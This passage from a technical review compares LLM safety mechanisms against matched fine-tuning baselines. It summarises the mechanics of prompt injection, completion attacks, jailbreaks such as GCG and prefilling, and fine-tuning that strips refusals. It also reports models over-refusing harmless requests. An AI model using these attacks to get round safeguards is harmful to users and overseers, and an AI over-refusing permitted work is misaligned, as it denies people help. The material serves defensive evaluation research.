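ASIDE receives a label for every token, whereas a standard model receives one undivided text. So the researchers put special tokens around the instructions and the data in the standard model's input, and added a prompt explaining which part was which. Without these, ASIDE might have done better simply because only its input marked where the data began.

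The standard arm is a helpful-only baseline. This kind of baseline was inadequate for the Safe Transformer, but here it is also the full-data baseline, because ASIDE learned only from ordinary instructions. Training the standard arm on refusals as well would have biased the comparison in its favor.

### How much the rotation helped

The tests cover indirect and direct prompt injection. In indirect injection, the injected instruction is in the data. BIPIA hides it in emails, web pages, tables and other texts, or in code. StruQ adds an instruction to print the word "hacked" to the data of 208 ordinary tasks, either at the end (StruQ-ID) or at both the beginning and the end (StruQ-OOD). In direct injection, a user tries to make the model break a rule in its instructions, such as keeping a password secret. The table shows the average ASR across the six models.

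| Benchmark | Standard (%) | ISE (%) | ASIDE (%) | Models on which ASIDE beat the standard arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 | 6 of 6 |
| BIPIA-code | 15.4 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 5 of 6 |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 | 6 of 6 |
| StruQ-OOD | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 5 of 6 |
| TensorTrust (direct) | 45.2 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gandalf (direct) | 56.1 | 52.8 | 46.7 | 5 of 6 |
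| Purple (direct) | 73.1 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 5 of 6 |
| RuLES (direct) | 72.1 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 3 of 6 |

ASIDE had the lower ASR in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of the seven exceptions, the difference was less than half a percentage point. The largest increase was for Llama 3.1 8B on RuLES, from 66.0% to 78.4%. ASR also rose from 68.8% to 75.9% for Llama 2 13B on Purple, and from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B on StruQ-OOD.

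Some benchmark averages hide losses on individual attacks. StruQ contains four attacks, and for Llama 3.1 8B the average success rate on StruQ-ID barely changed, from 43.3% to 41.3%. The success rate of the simplest attack, which only appends an instruction to the data, rose from 21.6% to 36.1%. The rate for an attack that first tells the model to ignore its previous instructions fell from 41.8% to 27.9%.

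ASIDE has the clearest theoretical advantage against StruQ's "completion" attack, which inserts a fake answer into the data, followed by what looks like the start of a new instruction. A standard model relies on markers in the text, which this attack imitates. ASIDE rotates the imitation markers along with the rest of the data. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published averages imply that this attack succeeded almost every time against the standard model and about 45% of the time against ASIDE.

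The average gains on StruQ depend heavily on one model, Qwen3 8B. Its standard version had an ASR of 47.0% on StruQ-ID, with a standard deviation of 29.3 points over three runs, while its ASIDE version had 8.1% ± 2.8. This 38.9-point improvement is the largest in the experiment, but with three runs and such a wide spread, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for it includes zero. Qwen3 8B accounts for 37% of the average gain on StruQ-ID and 70% on StruQ-OOD. Without it, the average gain would fall from 17.5 to 13.2 points on StruQ-ID and from 9.0 to 3.3 points on StruQ-OOD.

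The BIPIA-text result is much better supported. All six models improved, by 3.8 to 14.2 points, and no standard deviation in either arm was above 0.5. Zverev and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the model for each run. If they didn't, the standard deviations don't include variation from retraining.

The Mistral 7B result also calls for some caution. Its ASR on StruQ-ID fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, but its score on a separate test of how often a model follows the instructions it is given fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. A model that follows fewer instructions of any kind will also follow fewer injected ones. Zverev and colleagues attribute the lower instruction-following score to a brittle test, noting that Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, which compares answer quality, rose slightly. None of the other five models had such a large drop in instruction following.

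Zverev and colleagues also tested the rotation more directly. They ran a trained ASIDE model on 1,000 tasks with an instruction hidden in the data, first normally and then with ordinary instruction embeddings for the hidden instruction only. The model obeyed the hidden instruction almost twice as often in the second run, although the weights, the wording and the rest of the data were the same.

The swap is good evidence that a trained ASIDE model uses the rotation to determine which text to follow as instructions. Measuring the size of the gain still requires a comparison with the matched standard arm, because the ASIDE model learned in training to treat unrotated tokens as instructions and would naturally follow them more readily. A model trained without the rotation might also have learned to resist hidden instructions in some other way.

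### Two measurements of ISE

ISE had looked far better in its original evaluation, which also gave every model the same training data. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each role in a conversation (system instructions, user instructions, data and model output) its own vector. The model learns these vectors during fine-tuning and adds the matching one to each token's embedding. For the tests with StruQ attacks, the team trained Llama 2 13B with and without the vectors on a cleaned Alpaca set of 51,760 examples.

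They had two baselines. One separated instructions from data with ordinary text and the other with newly created special tokens. The second is very close to the standard arm in the ASIDE experiment, which makes it possible to put the two sets of results for Llama 2 13B side by side:

| Position of the injected order | Experiment | Standard model with special tokens, ASR (%) | ISE, ASR (%) | Gain (points) |
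|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the data | Wu and colleagues | 49.4 | 33.7 | 15.7 |
| End of the data | Zverev and colleagues | 45.3 | 44.2 | 1.1 |
| Both ends | Wu and colleagues | 49.3 | 38.9 | 10.3 |
| Both ends | Zverev and colleagues | 54.6 | 54.9 | −0.3 |

Zverev and colleagues take the disappearance of ISE's gain as a sign that their baseline is strong. But the results don't support the idea that a weak earlier baseline alone explained the gain. The later baseline was 4.1 points better than the earlier one when the instruction came at the end, and 5.3 points worse when it came at both ends. ISE itself worsened much more, by 10.6 and 16.0 points respectively.

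When the order came at the end, nearly all of ISE's deterioration was on the completion attack. ISE resisted that attack 40% of the time in the 2024 experiment and less than 2% of the time in the later one. Its results on the other three attacks differed by less than four percentage points between the experiments.

Each comparison gave all its models the same training data, but their estimates of the same mechanism's effect on the same starting model differ by 15 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap. The answers in the training data came from different sources. Wu and colleagues sampled the model's outputs at random, whereas the later team always took the most probable token. Wu and colleagues also used one fixed learning rate, the highest of the four that the later team tried. That could matter more for ISE than for ASIDE, because ISE has to learn its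 vectors, while ASIDE's rotation is there from the start. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

The later experiment's results were, if anything, worse for ISE than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, ISE slightly improved the average on StruQ-OOD, but in the reported results its average ASR is 5.8 points higher than the standard arm's. Most of that gap comes from Mistral, whose ASR rose from 24.3% to 55.8% with ISE.

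### Equal safety data for UpSafe°C

A mechanism that blocks harmful requests usually needs safety data, but ASIDE did not, because every ordinary task already teaches the model the difference between instructions and data.

Sun and colleagues built UpSafe°C by adding safety experts to three layers of an existing model. To choose the layers, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal states and picked the three layers whose classifiers best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In those layers, they made three copies of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. The copies became the safety experts, and the original stayed as a general expert.

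For each token, a router scores all four experts, and the two with the highest scores process the token. If their scores are 0.5 and 0.3, their outputs are combined with weights of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%.

Training takes place in two stages, with data from a safety dataset called STAR-1:

1. The safety experts and the router train on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, for 20 passes. The general expert is switched off.
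2. The router alone trains for 10 passes on the same 1,000 requests and 915 harmless ones. An additional term in the loss pushes it toward the safety experts for harmful requests and the general expert for harmless ones.

Besides the starting model, there are two comparison arms. One is ordinary SFT, and the other has the same safety experts as UpSafe°C but trains them in a single stage. The appendix confirms that both saw all 1,915 examples. It also shows how much else differed:

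| | SFT | Single-stage | UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different examples | 1,915 | 1,915 | 1,915 |
| Harmful examples, counting repeats | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless examples, counting repeats | 27,450 | 27,450 | 9,150 |
| Trainable parameters | 20–34 million | 1.6–1.9 billion | 1.6–1.9 billion, then about 50,000 |

Sun and colleagues tested three instruct models and three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They report the percentage of safe answers on four benchmarks of harmful requests, and the ASRs below are 100 minus their averages. The last column is the share of UpSafe°C's ASR reduction that SFT achieved without new architecture. For the first model, it is (21.36 − 12.36) / (21.36 − 8.45) = 9.00/12.91, or 70%.

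| Starting model | Starting ASR (%) | SFT (%) | Single-stage (%) | UpSafe°C (%) | SFT's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.36 | 12.36 | 12.11 | 8.45 | 70% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.21 | 15.72 | 13.17 | 7.37 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 15.14 | 10.15 | 12.42 | 6.22 | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.53 | 13.66 | 15.42 | 10.18 | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.33 | 14.63 | 15.78 | 13.48 | 96% |
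| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.83 | 11.00 | 10.02 | 8.24 | 90% |

UpSafe°C lowered the ASR of the first reasoning model by 35 points relative to the original model, but by only 3.5 points relative to the SFT arm. SFT accounts for so much of the reduction in the reasoning models partly because they started out much less safe, which left more room for any safety data to improve them. UpSafe°C's ASR is 1.2 to 8.4 points lower than SFT's, with an average difference of 3.9 points.

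The smallest of these advantages, 1.2 points on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, could easily be chance. The arms still differ on only two benchmarks, which have 370 and 250 prompts, so the difference between two arms' averages has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, assuming the arms' results are independent. The 8.4-point advantage on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is far too large to be chance.

### What the training recipe contributed

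The single-stage arm has the same architecture as UpSafe°C, but its ASR was higher than that of SFT on three of the six models and 0.2 points higher on average across all six. Adding safety experts and training them in a single stage therefore gave no improvement, on average, over SFT on the same data. UpSafe°C's average advantage appeared only with two-stage training.

The recipe may well still need the expert architecture, since the second stage trains a router and a standard model has none. But a standard model could follow part of the recipe by training on the harmful requests first and the mixture afterwards, which Sun and colleagues did not test. If that lowered its ASR by three or four points, the order of the examples would explain most of the remaining gap.

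UpSafe°C also has the advantage of more trainable parameters. Its first stage trains 56 to 91 times as many as the SFT arm, which used LoRA adapters. The single-stage results suggest that training many parameters is not enough to beat SFT, at least when they are in safety experts. A more direct control would be a standard model that trained the original MLPs in the same three layers. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, those MLPs have about 530 million parameters, a third as many as the added experts and 25 times as many as the adapters.

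Tuning effort is harder to compare. All three arms used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally well. Sun and colleagues also tested many variations of their own design, including the number of safety experts and the choice of layers. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, UpSafe°C on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 9.2% with the experts in layers 13, 17 and 18. With the experts in layers 8 to 10 and everything else unchanged, the ASR was 24.0%, slightly worse than the SFT arm's 22.4%. To their credit, the researchers chose the layers by the classifier's loss and not by the attack results, but the SFT arm had no comparable improvements.

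Another of their experiments treats the two arms unequally after safety training has finished. They trained the Llama models further on mathematics problems, mixed with one harmful example in every ten, to test how well the safety training would last. The ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 22.4% to 66.4% for the SFT arm, but only from 9.2% to 23.2% for UpSafe°C. However, they froze UpSafe°C's safety experts and router during this extra training and did not give the SFT arm the equivalent protection, which would have been to freeze its adapter while training the rest of the model. The result is useful to a developer who controls the further training, but it is weak evidence on whether safety experts are inherently more durable than ordinary safety fine-tuning.

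### Built-in classifiers and a single safety token

The fine-tuned arm of Li and Kim also comes close to a full match, since it shared the training settings of their built-in classifier model as well as the safety data. On further attacks, its results varied as widely as they had between plain and prefilled requests:

| Attack | SFT, ASR (%) | Built-in classifier, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests from ALERT, four types | 0.11–0.40 | 0.00–0.03 |
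| Plain requests from HEx-PHI | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| AutoDAN, automatically written jailbreaks | 13.08 | 0.77 |
| GCG, an optimised string of characters after the request | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, AdvBench | 89 | 0 |

SFT left almost no room for improvement on ALERT, which also supplied all the harmful training examples. The classifier's advantage appeared on attacks that looked less like the training data. The last attack repeatedly samples answers with different settings until one is harmful. Since the request doesn't change, the SFT model must have been able to recognise the requests and still have produced harmful answers some of the time. A system that checks the answer as the model writes it has an obvious advantage against this attack.

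SafeToken trains far fewer parameters than one of its baselines, which is the opposite of the imbalance in UpSafe°C. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal signs of refusal in reasoning models drop sharply at the first token of the answer. SafeToken therefore inserts one artificial token at that point and trains only its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. The baseline is full fine-tuning with STAR-1, which updates all 8 billion parameters. SafeToken was trained on 1,000 examples prepared in the same way as STAR-1.

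With nearly equal data, full fine-tuning did as well as SafeToken or better on every test of harmful requests, for all three starting models. For the distilled Llama 8B model, the ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 50.8% to 23.2% with SafeToken and to 7.8% with full fine-tuning. On the plain requests of AdvBench, it fell from 35.0% to 0.6% with SafeToken and to 0.0% with full fine-tuning. However, SafeToken greatly reduced the ASR with very few parameters, and it refused fewer harmless requests than full fine-tuning did.

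Yang and colleagues also ran a control that matched the number of trainable parameters. They trained the same kind of token on the same data with the same settings but put it at the start of the prompt. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the ASR for the 8B model was 41.9% with the token at the start and 2.2% with the token just before the answer.

With the token at the front, the trained model had a higher ASR than the starting model's 37.3%. The gap was wider for the 7B model, at 64.9% with the front token and 49.2% for the starting model. Training on safe answers should not make a model less safe, so the shared settings were probably wrong for the front position. This makes the result weaker evidence for the importance of position than it appears. Position surely has some effect, but measuring it would require a separate search for the best settings at each position.

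### Other attacks, models and data

These experiments all test a mechanism under fixed conditions, so even a fair comparison does not show how the result would change under different ones. Most of the attacks were designed before the mechanisms they tested. An attacker who knew that a model rotated its data tokens or inserted a safety token could look for weaknesses in that design. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers only limited protection against attacks that adapt to it.

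The models in the matched comparisons have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the effects vary widely even within this narrow range. On StruQ-ID, ASIDE gained 0.6 points with Llama 2 7B and 38.9 with Qwen3 8B, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model, let alone one ten times as large. UpSafe°C beat SFT by 3.9 points on both the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. ASIDE's use of plain pretrained models keeps earlier safety training out of the comparison, but it doesn't show what the rotation adds to a model that has already had that training, which a developer would want to know.

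Better training data can nearly eliminate a mechanism's advantage. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison after adding injected instructions to some of the training examples, paired with answers that ignored them, and again gave both models the same data. When the injected instruction came at the end of the text, as in the new training examples, the ASR of the standard model with special tokens fell from 49.4% to 0.8%, and that of ISE from 33.7% to 0.2%. The new data thus lowered the standard model's ASR by 48.6 points and reduced ISE's advantage from 15.7 points to 0.6. When the instruction came at both the beginning and the end, which the training examples had not covered, ISE kept a lead of 7.3 points, with an ASR of 9.7% against 17.1%.

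## Experiments that change only the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data can make a model either safer or less safe when it handles harmful requests, and the effect can be as strong as in Wu and colleagues' prompt injection results. Several experiments keep the architecture fixed and vary the examples, the answers or the training settings. They show how much a fine-tuned baseline's safety can vary without an architectural mechanism.

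### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no openly harmful content, written to teach the model to put obedience first, had a similar effect on both models. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, but less.

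Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether poor training settings cause the loss of safety after fine-tuning. With ordinary settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 15.96% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18.46% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The researchers varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and how many batches the model processed before each update. The best settings lowered the ASR to 4.62% and 8.08%, respectively. The table shows the ASR of three chat models fine-tuned on Dolly, with ordinary settings before the arrow and the best settings after it.

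| Starting model | AdvBench, plain requests, ASR (%) | WildJailbreak, disguised requests, ASR (%) | Score on harmless requests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 15.96 → 4.62 | 57.50 → 48.85 | 80.48 → 74.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.46 → 13.27 | 83.10 → 66.70 | 88.57 → 80.00 |
| Phi 3B | 49.04 → 18.27 | 79.95 → 65.65 | 82.86 → 77.62 |

Settings clearly matter a great deal for plain requests and less for disguised ones. All three models also lost 5 to 9 points on harmless requests, so some of the improvement may just come from the models refusing more often.

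The choice of data mattered even more. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from another ordinary dataset, ORCA, left the ASR at 0.0%, and 50,000 examples gave 0.19%. ORCA resembled a safety dataset slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but Kim and colleagues considered the similarity far too low to explain the result.

Their main explanation is that large updates push the weights out of a "safety basin", a region in which the model still refuses. As they added more random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while usefulness declined only slowly. LoRA, which limits how far the weights move, gave an ASR of 3.72% on AdvBench after training on Dolly, compared with 15.96% for full fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from recent work that are compatible with this one, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an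 answer.

The prompt template may also affect the results. Qi and colleagues used different system prompts with different datasets, and the models' harmfulness scores differed between those prompts even before fine-tuning. An experiment that changes the template along with the data therefore mixes the effects of both.

Harmless data does not always do damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on tasks whose answers they could check. For each task they kept the version with the best accuracy and put 1,840 harmful requests to it. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged this share of the answers harmful:

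| Starting model | Before (%) | Maths problems (%) | Science reasoning (%) | Multiple choice (%) | True or false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.39 | 11.23 | 10.76 | 10.65 | 17.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.11 | 6.93 | 3.62 | 6.51 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.01 | 8.46 | 14.15 | 48.74 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80 | 7.03 | 5.71 | 35.76 | 7.10 |

The two very high Qwen figures for multiple choice are misleading because these models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, and Llama Guard judged many of those letters unsafe. Apart from those two results, Qwen3-4B became much safer and the 8B models changed little. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, so whether a baseline looks damaged can depend on the number of passes.

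Feng and colleagues built the Safe Transformer from the smallest model in the table. Fine-tuning on each of the four tasks raised that model's rate of harmful answers, whereas Feng and colleagues' helpful-only baseline had a lower ASR than the starting model. The two teams used different training data, attacks and judges, and any of these could explain the difference.

Poor training settings can therefore make a helpful-only baseline weaker than it needs to be. Suppose a model with a new safety mechanism, trained on Dolly, has an ASR of 3%. That is 13 points lower than Kim and colleagues' ordinary Llama model but only 1.6 points lower than their best-tuned one, and neither of those models was trained on added refusals. The mechanism might have protected the model from damage, but better training settings would have done nearly as much.

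### How many refusals a baseline needs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added safety examples to the ordinary instructions on which they fine-tuned models such as LLaMA. When safety examples made up just 3% of the data, or a few hundred examples, the models became substantially safer and lost little capability on standard benchmarks. With too much safety data, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its theoretical assumptions, that mixing in safety data limits the loss of safety.

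Kim and colleagues mixed Bianchi and colleagues' safety data into their own training runs. The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 15.96% to 4.81% with Dolly and from 18.46% to 9.81% with Alpaca. Better training settings without any safety data had given slightly lower ASRs in both cases. A-GEM, which also corrects updates that conflict with the safety examples, lowered the ASR to 0.58% with Dolly and 2.31% with Alpaca. However, the model's score for following instructions fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10 with Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.16 with Alpaca. The same safety data can therefore produce different baselines, depending on how the training uses it.

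The balance between harmful and harmless examples affects over-refusal too. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with helpful answers. Their loss has a weight, λ, for the harmless part:

loss = loss on harmful prompts + λ × loss on harmless prompts

For Gemma 2 2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, and the ASR only from 0.1% to 1.8%. The model with λ = 0 would have the lower ASR in almost any comparison, but few people would want to use it. Coalson and Hong's training procedure is more elaborate than SFT, so an ordinary baseline might have a worse trade-off between ASR and answering harmless prompts.

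### Who writes the answers

Two baselines trained on the same prompts can still differ because different models wrote the answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, using harmful requests in plain and disguised form. They kept cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. In the "fresh" arm, they trained the model to respond to the disguised request with its own answer to the plain one. In the "stale" arm, they used answers from an older model instead (Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

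Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each arm and chose the version with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on separate validation data.

| Model | Answers | ClearHarm, ASR (%) | WildguardTest, ASR (%) | XSTest, harmless requests answered (%) | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Starting model | 88.8 | 51.4 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
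| | Stale | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| | Fresh | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Starting model | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | Stale | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| | Fresh | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Starting model | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | Stale | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| | Fresh | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Both Gemma models had a lower ASR with stale answers, while Gemini had a lower ASR with fresh ones. For all three models, the arm with the lower ASR on both attack sets also answered fewer harmless requests on both harmless sets. Changing the source of the answers seems to have traded safety against helpfulness in each model, without making either arm clearly better. Yet a paper that reported only ClearHarm would show a gap of almost 30 points between two Gemma 3 4B arms with the same architecture.

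On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the stale arm scored slightly lower than the fresh one for all three models, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

Coalson and Hong found a clearer advantage for training on a model's own responses. They compared Gemma 2 2B trained on its own responses with the same model trained on fixed ones, including refusals by Llama 3 8B. Training on its own responses gave a 46.8% lower ASR and a 5.6% higher rate of answering harmless requests. Because the model also answered more harmless requests, a greater general tendency to refuse cannot explain the lower ASR.

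### What the refusal says

The wording of the refusals also matters. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. They paired the harmful prompts with fixed refusals, with answers from the matching chat model, or with answers that analysed why the request was harmful. To get these analyses from Qwen and Llama, they first had to weaken the chat models' tendency to give stock refusals. After this fine-tuning, they trained every model on another 10,000 harmless examples to measure how much safety remained. The figures are the shares of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after this extra training.

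| Starting model | Fixed refusals (%) | Chat model's answers (%) | Explanatory answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Replacing fixed refusals with explanations lowered the rate by 7 to 20 points before the extra training and by 16 to 19 points after it. The 14.44-point gap between the Safe Transformer and its SFT baseline is within the 7-to-20-point range. These models gave many harmful answers even with 10% safety examples, so Bianchi and colleagues' 3% is not a universal threshold.

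Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is easy to memorise and overwrite because it has little connection to the request. In one of their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. But length may contribute to the effect. The explanatory answers for Llama averaged 117 words, so 1,000 of them contain far more text to learn from than 1,000 short refusals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not separate length from the other differences.

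For Llama, the immediate advantage of explanatory answers also depends on the test. On XSTest, the model trained on explanatory answers refused 75.5% of unsafe prompts and the one trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0%, with nearly equal over-refusal. The difference was clearer after further training on 7,473 maths problems, which cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanatory answers and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

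The Safe Transformer lacks a full-data baseline. Training one on the twelve refusal templates that Feng and colleagues used would mean using the weakest kind of answer in this experiment. Explanatory refusals to the same harmful prompts would probably make a stronger baseline.

### Where the refusal begins

Ordinary safety data puts the refusal at the start of the answer, and models learn to put it there too. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, sent 800 attacks to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Refusal words appeared within the first five tokens of 441 answers and later in only two. If an attack gets the model past its opening words, the model may therefore be unlikely to refuse later.

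Yuan and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they put the opening of a harmful answer in each safety example, cut it off at a random point, and followed it with a refusal. They excluded the harmful text from the loss, so the model learns only to stop and refuse. Second, they added a loss term that trains the model to predict "sorry" after every token of a harmful answer. Their method changes the training objective as well as the data, but not the architecture.

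In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 70B on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 safety examples, then tested it with six attacks. CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting so that the model simply continues a text, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

| Safety training | Average ASR, six attacks (%) | CompletingAttack (%) | CodeAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
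| Refusals at the start | 70.6 | 95.0 | 86.0 |
| With harmful openings | 47.3 | 25.0 | 88.0 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 14.6 | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| With both changes | 8.8 | 4.0 | 21.5 |

The new arms were also trained on 3,000 harmful answers that were missing from the ordinary arm's data. To check whether this extra data was responsible for the improvement, Yuan and colleagues used the same harmful answers to train a model with preference tuning. Its average ASR was about 61%, so the extra data explains little of the improvement.

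However, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0% with both changes. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced it to 18.0%, while the average ASR rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The over-refusal test used the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble those 200, so over-refusal may fall less on other harmless requests.

These results affect how to read Li and Kim's comparison, in which plain SFT had an ASR of 92.7% when the attacker supplied the start of the answer. Their built-in classifier had a large advantage over a model that had learned to refuse only at the beginning of an answer. Including harmful openings in the SFT data would have made the baseline much stronger and might have removed much of the gap.

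### Stronger training-based baselines

Coalson and Hong compared their method with four others that change a model's training but leave its structure alone:

- Augmented refusal training uses harmful openings followed by refusals, much like Yuan and colleagues' first change.
- CAT alters the numerical representation of a prompt to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist.
- LAT does the same with the model's internal states.
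- DeepRefusal removes the "refusal direction", a pattern in the internal states that normally triggers refusal, at random layers and tokens. The model then has to learn to refuse without it.

Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment, extends this last idea. It finds a refusal direction, removes it, trains the model to refuse again, then looks for the next direction. Each round removes all directions found so far, so that an attack that suppresses one should leave others working. The finished model has the same structure as the starting model.

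They tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks. The ASRs are averages over models and attacks, and the last column gives the five models' average result on 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Method | Average ASR (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 28.4 | 92.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 58.8 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46.4 |
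| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61.2 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 79.6 |

LAT reduced the ASR by 93% relative to the starting models. The Safe Transformer reduced it by 91%, but on a different model and against different attacks. A drop this large is therefore not evidence that a method needs a new architecture. The 0.4-point difference between LAT and fail-closed alignment was not statistically significant, but LAT answered far fewer harmless prompts.

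Augmented refusal training ranks last largely because of its result on one model, Gemma 2 9B. It reduced that model's ASR only from 47.5% to 39.6%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. The run may simply have had unsuitable settings. Without Gemma 2 9B, the method's average ASR would be 4.0%, about the same as CAT's.

The comparison was also uneven in ways that favoured the new method. Coalson and Hong used released versions of the baselines where possible and trained the rest with the recommended settings. For their own method, they picked the training round with the lowest ASR on 50 separate harmful prompts. They also added 200 XSTest prompts to its training data, and they call these prompts critical for preventing indiscriminate refusal. Some of the method's lead on harmless requests may come from those prompts, which might have improved the baselines too.

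### What "the same data" has to specify

A statement that the baseline shares the new method's helpful-response data isn't enough to show how closely the two arms match. The paper also has to specify the prompts, the source of the answers, the number of examples and training passes, the proportion of refusals and how each arm was tuned. The Safe Transformer's SFT baseline matches the helpful half of the data well, but the largest mismatches are in the harmful prompts and refusals, which the phrase "helpful-response data" doesn't cover.

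A baseline with the best answers, the best mixture and unlimited tuning is arguably no longer a control. Adding harmful openings or LAT to the baseline gives it information or a training objective that the new method lacks. If the baseline then has a lower attack success rate, this does not show that the mechanism is useless, because the mechanism might also benefit from the same additions. The strengthened baseline is a competing method, and the comparison still needs a control with matched data.

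But tuning the learning rate or the number of passes over the data adds no new examples. Searches of equal size in both arms limit this tuning, provided that a rule fixed in advance picks the best version in each. Irpan and colleagues' combined score on separate validation data is a good template for such a rule.

The rule for choosing a version from a search can matter as much as the search itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's updates after training to preserve safety. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science task, the most accurate version gave harmful answers 6.72% of the time, and the safest version 3.29%. Both came from the same search, and their accuracy differed by only 2.2 points. A researcher who chose the new method's version by safety and the baseline's by accuracy could therefore make the new method appear to halve the rate of harmful answers even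 if it were no better than the baseline.

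## Counting wrongly refused requests and lost ability

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, and trained models sometimes come close to refusing everything. *ASGuard* (2025) reports fine-tuned models with an ASR of zero, but one also refused almost every harmless request, and another's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped to 43.1.

A comparison can guard against this by also measuring how often each arm refuses harmless requests and how well it still does ordinary tasks. The judge that scores the attacks may be unable to count wrongly refused requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that a harm classifier correctly labels a refusal as safe content, even when the request was harmless.

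### XSTest

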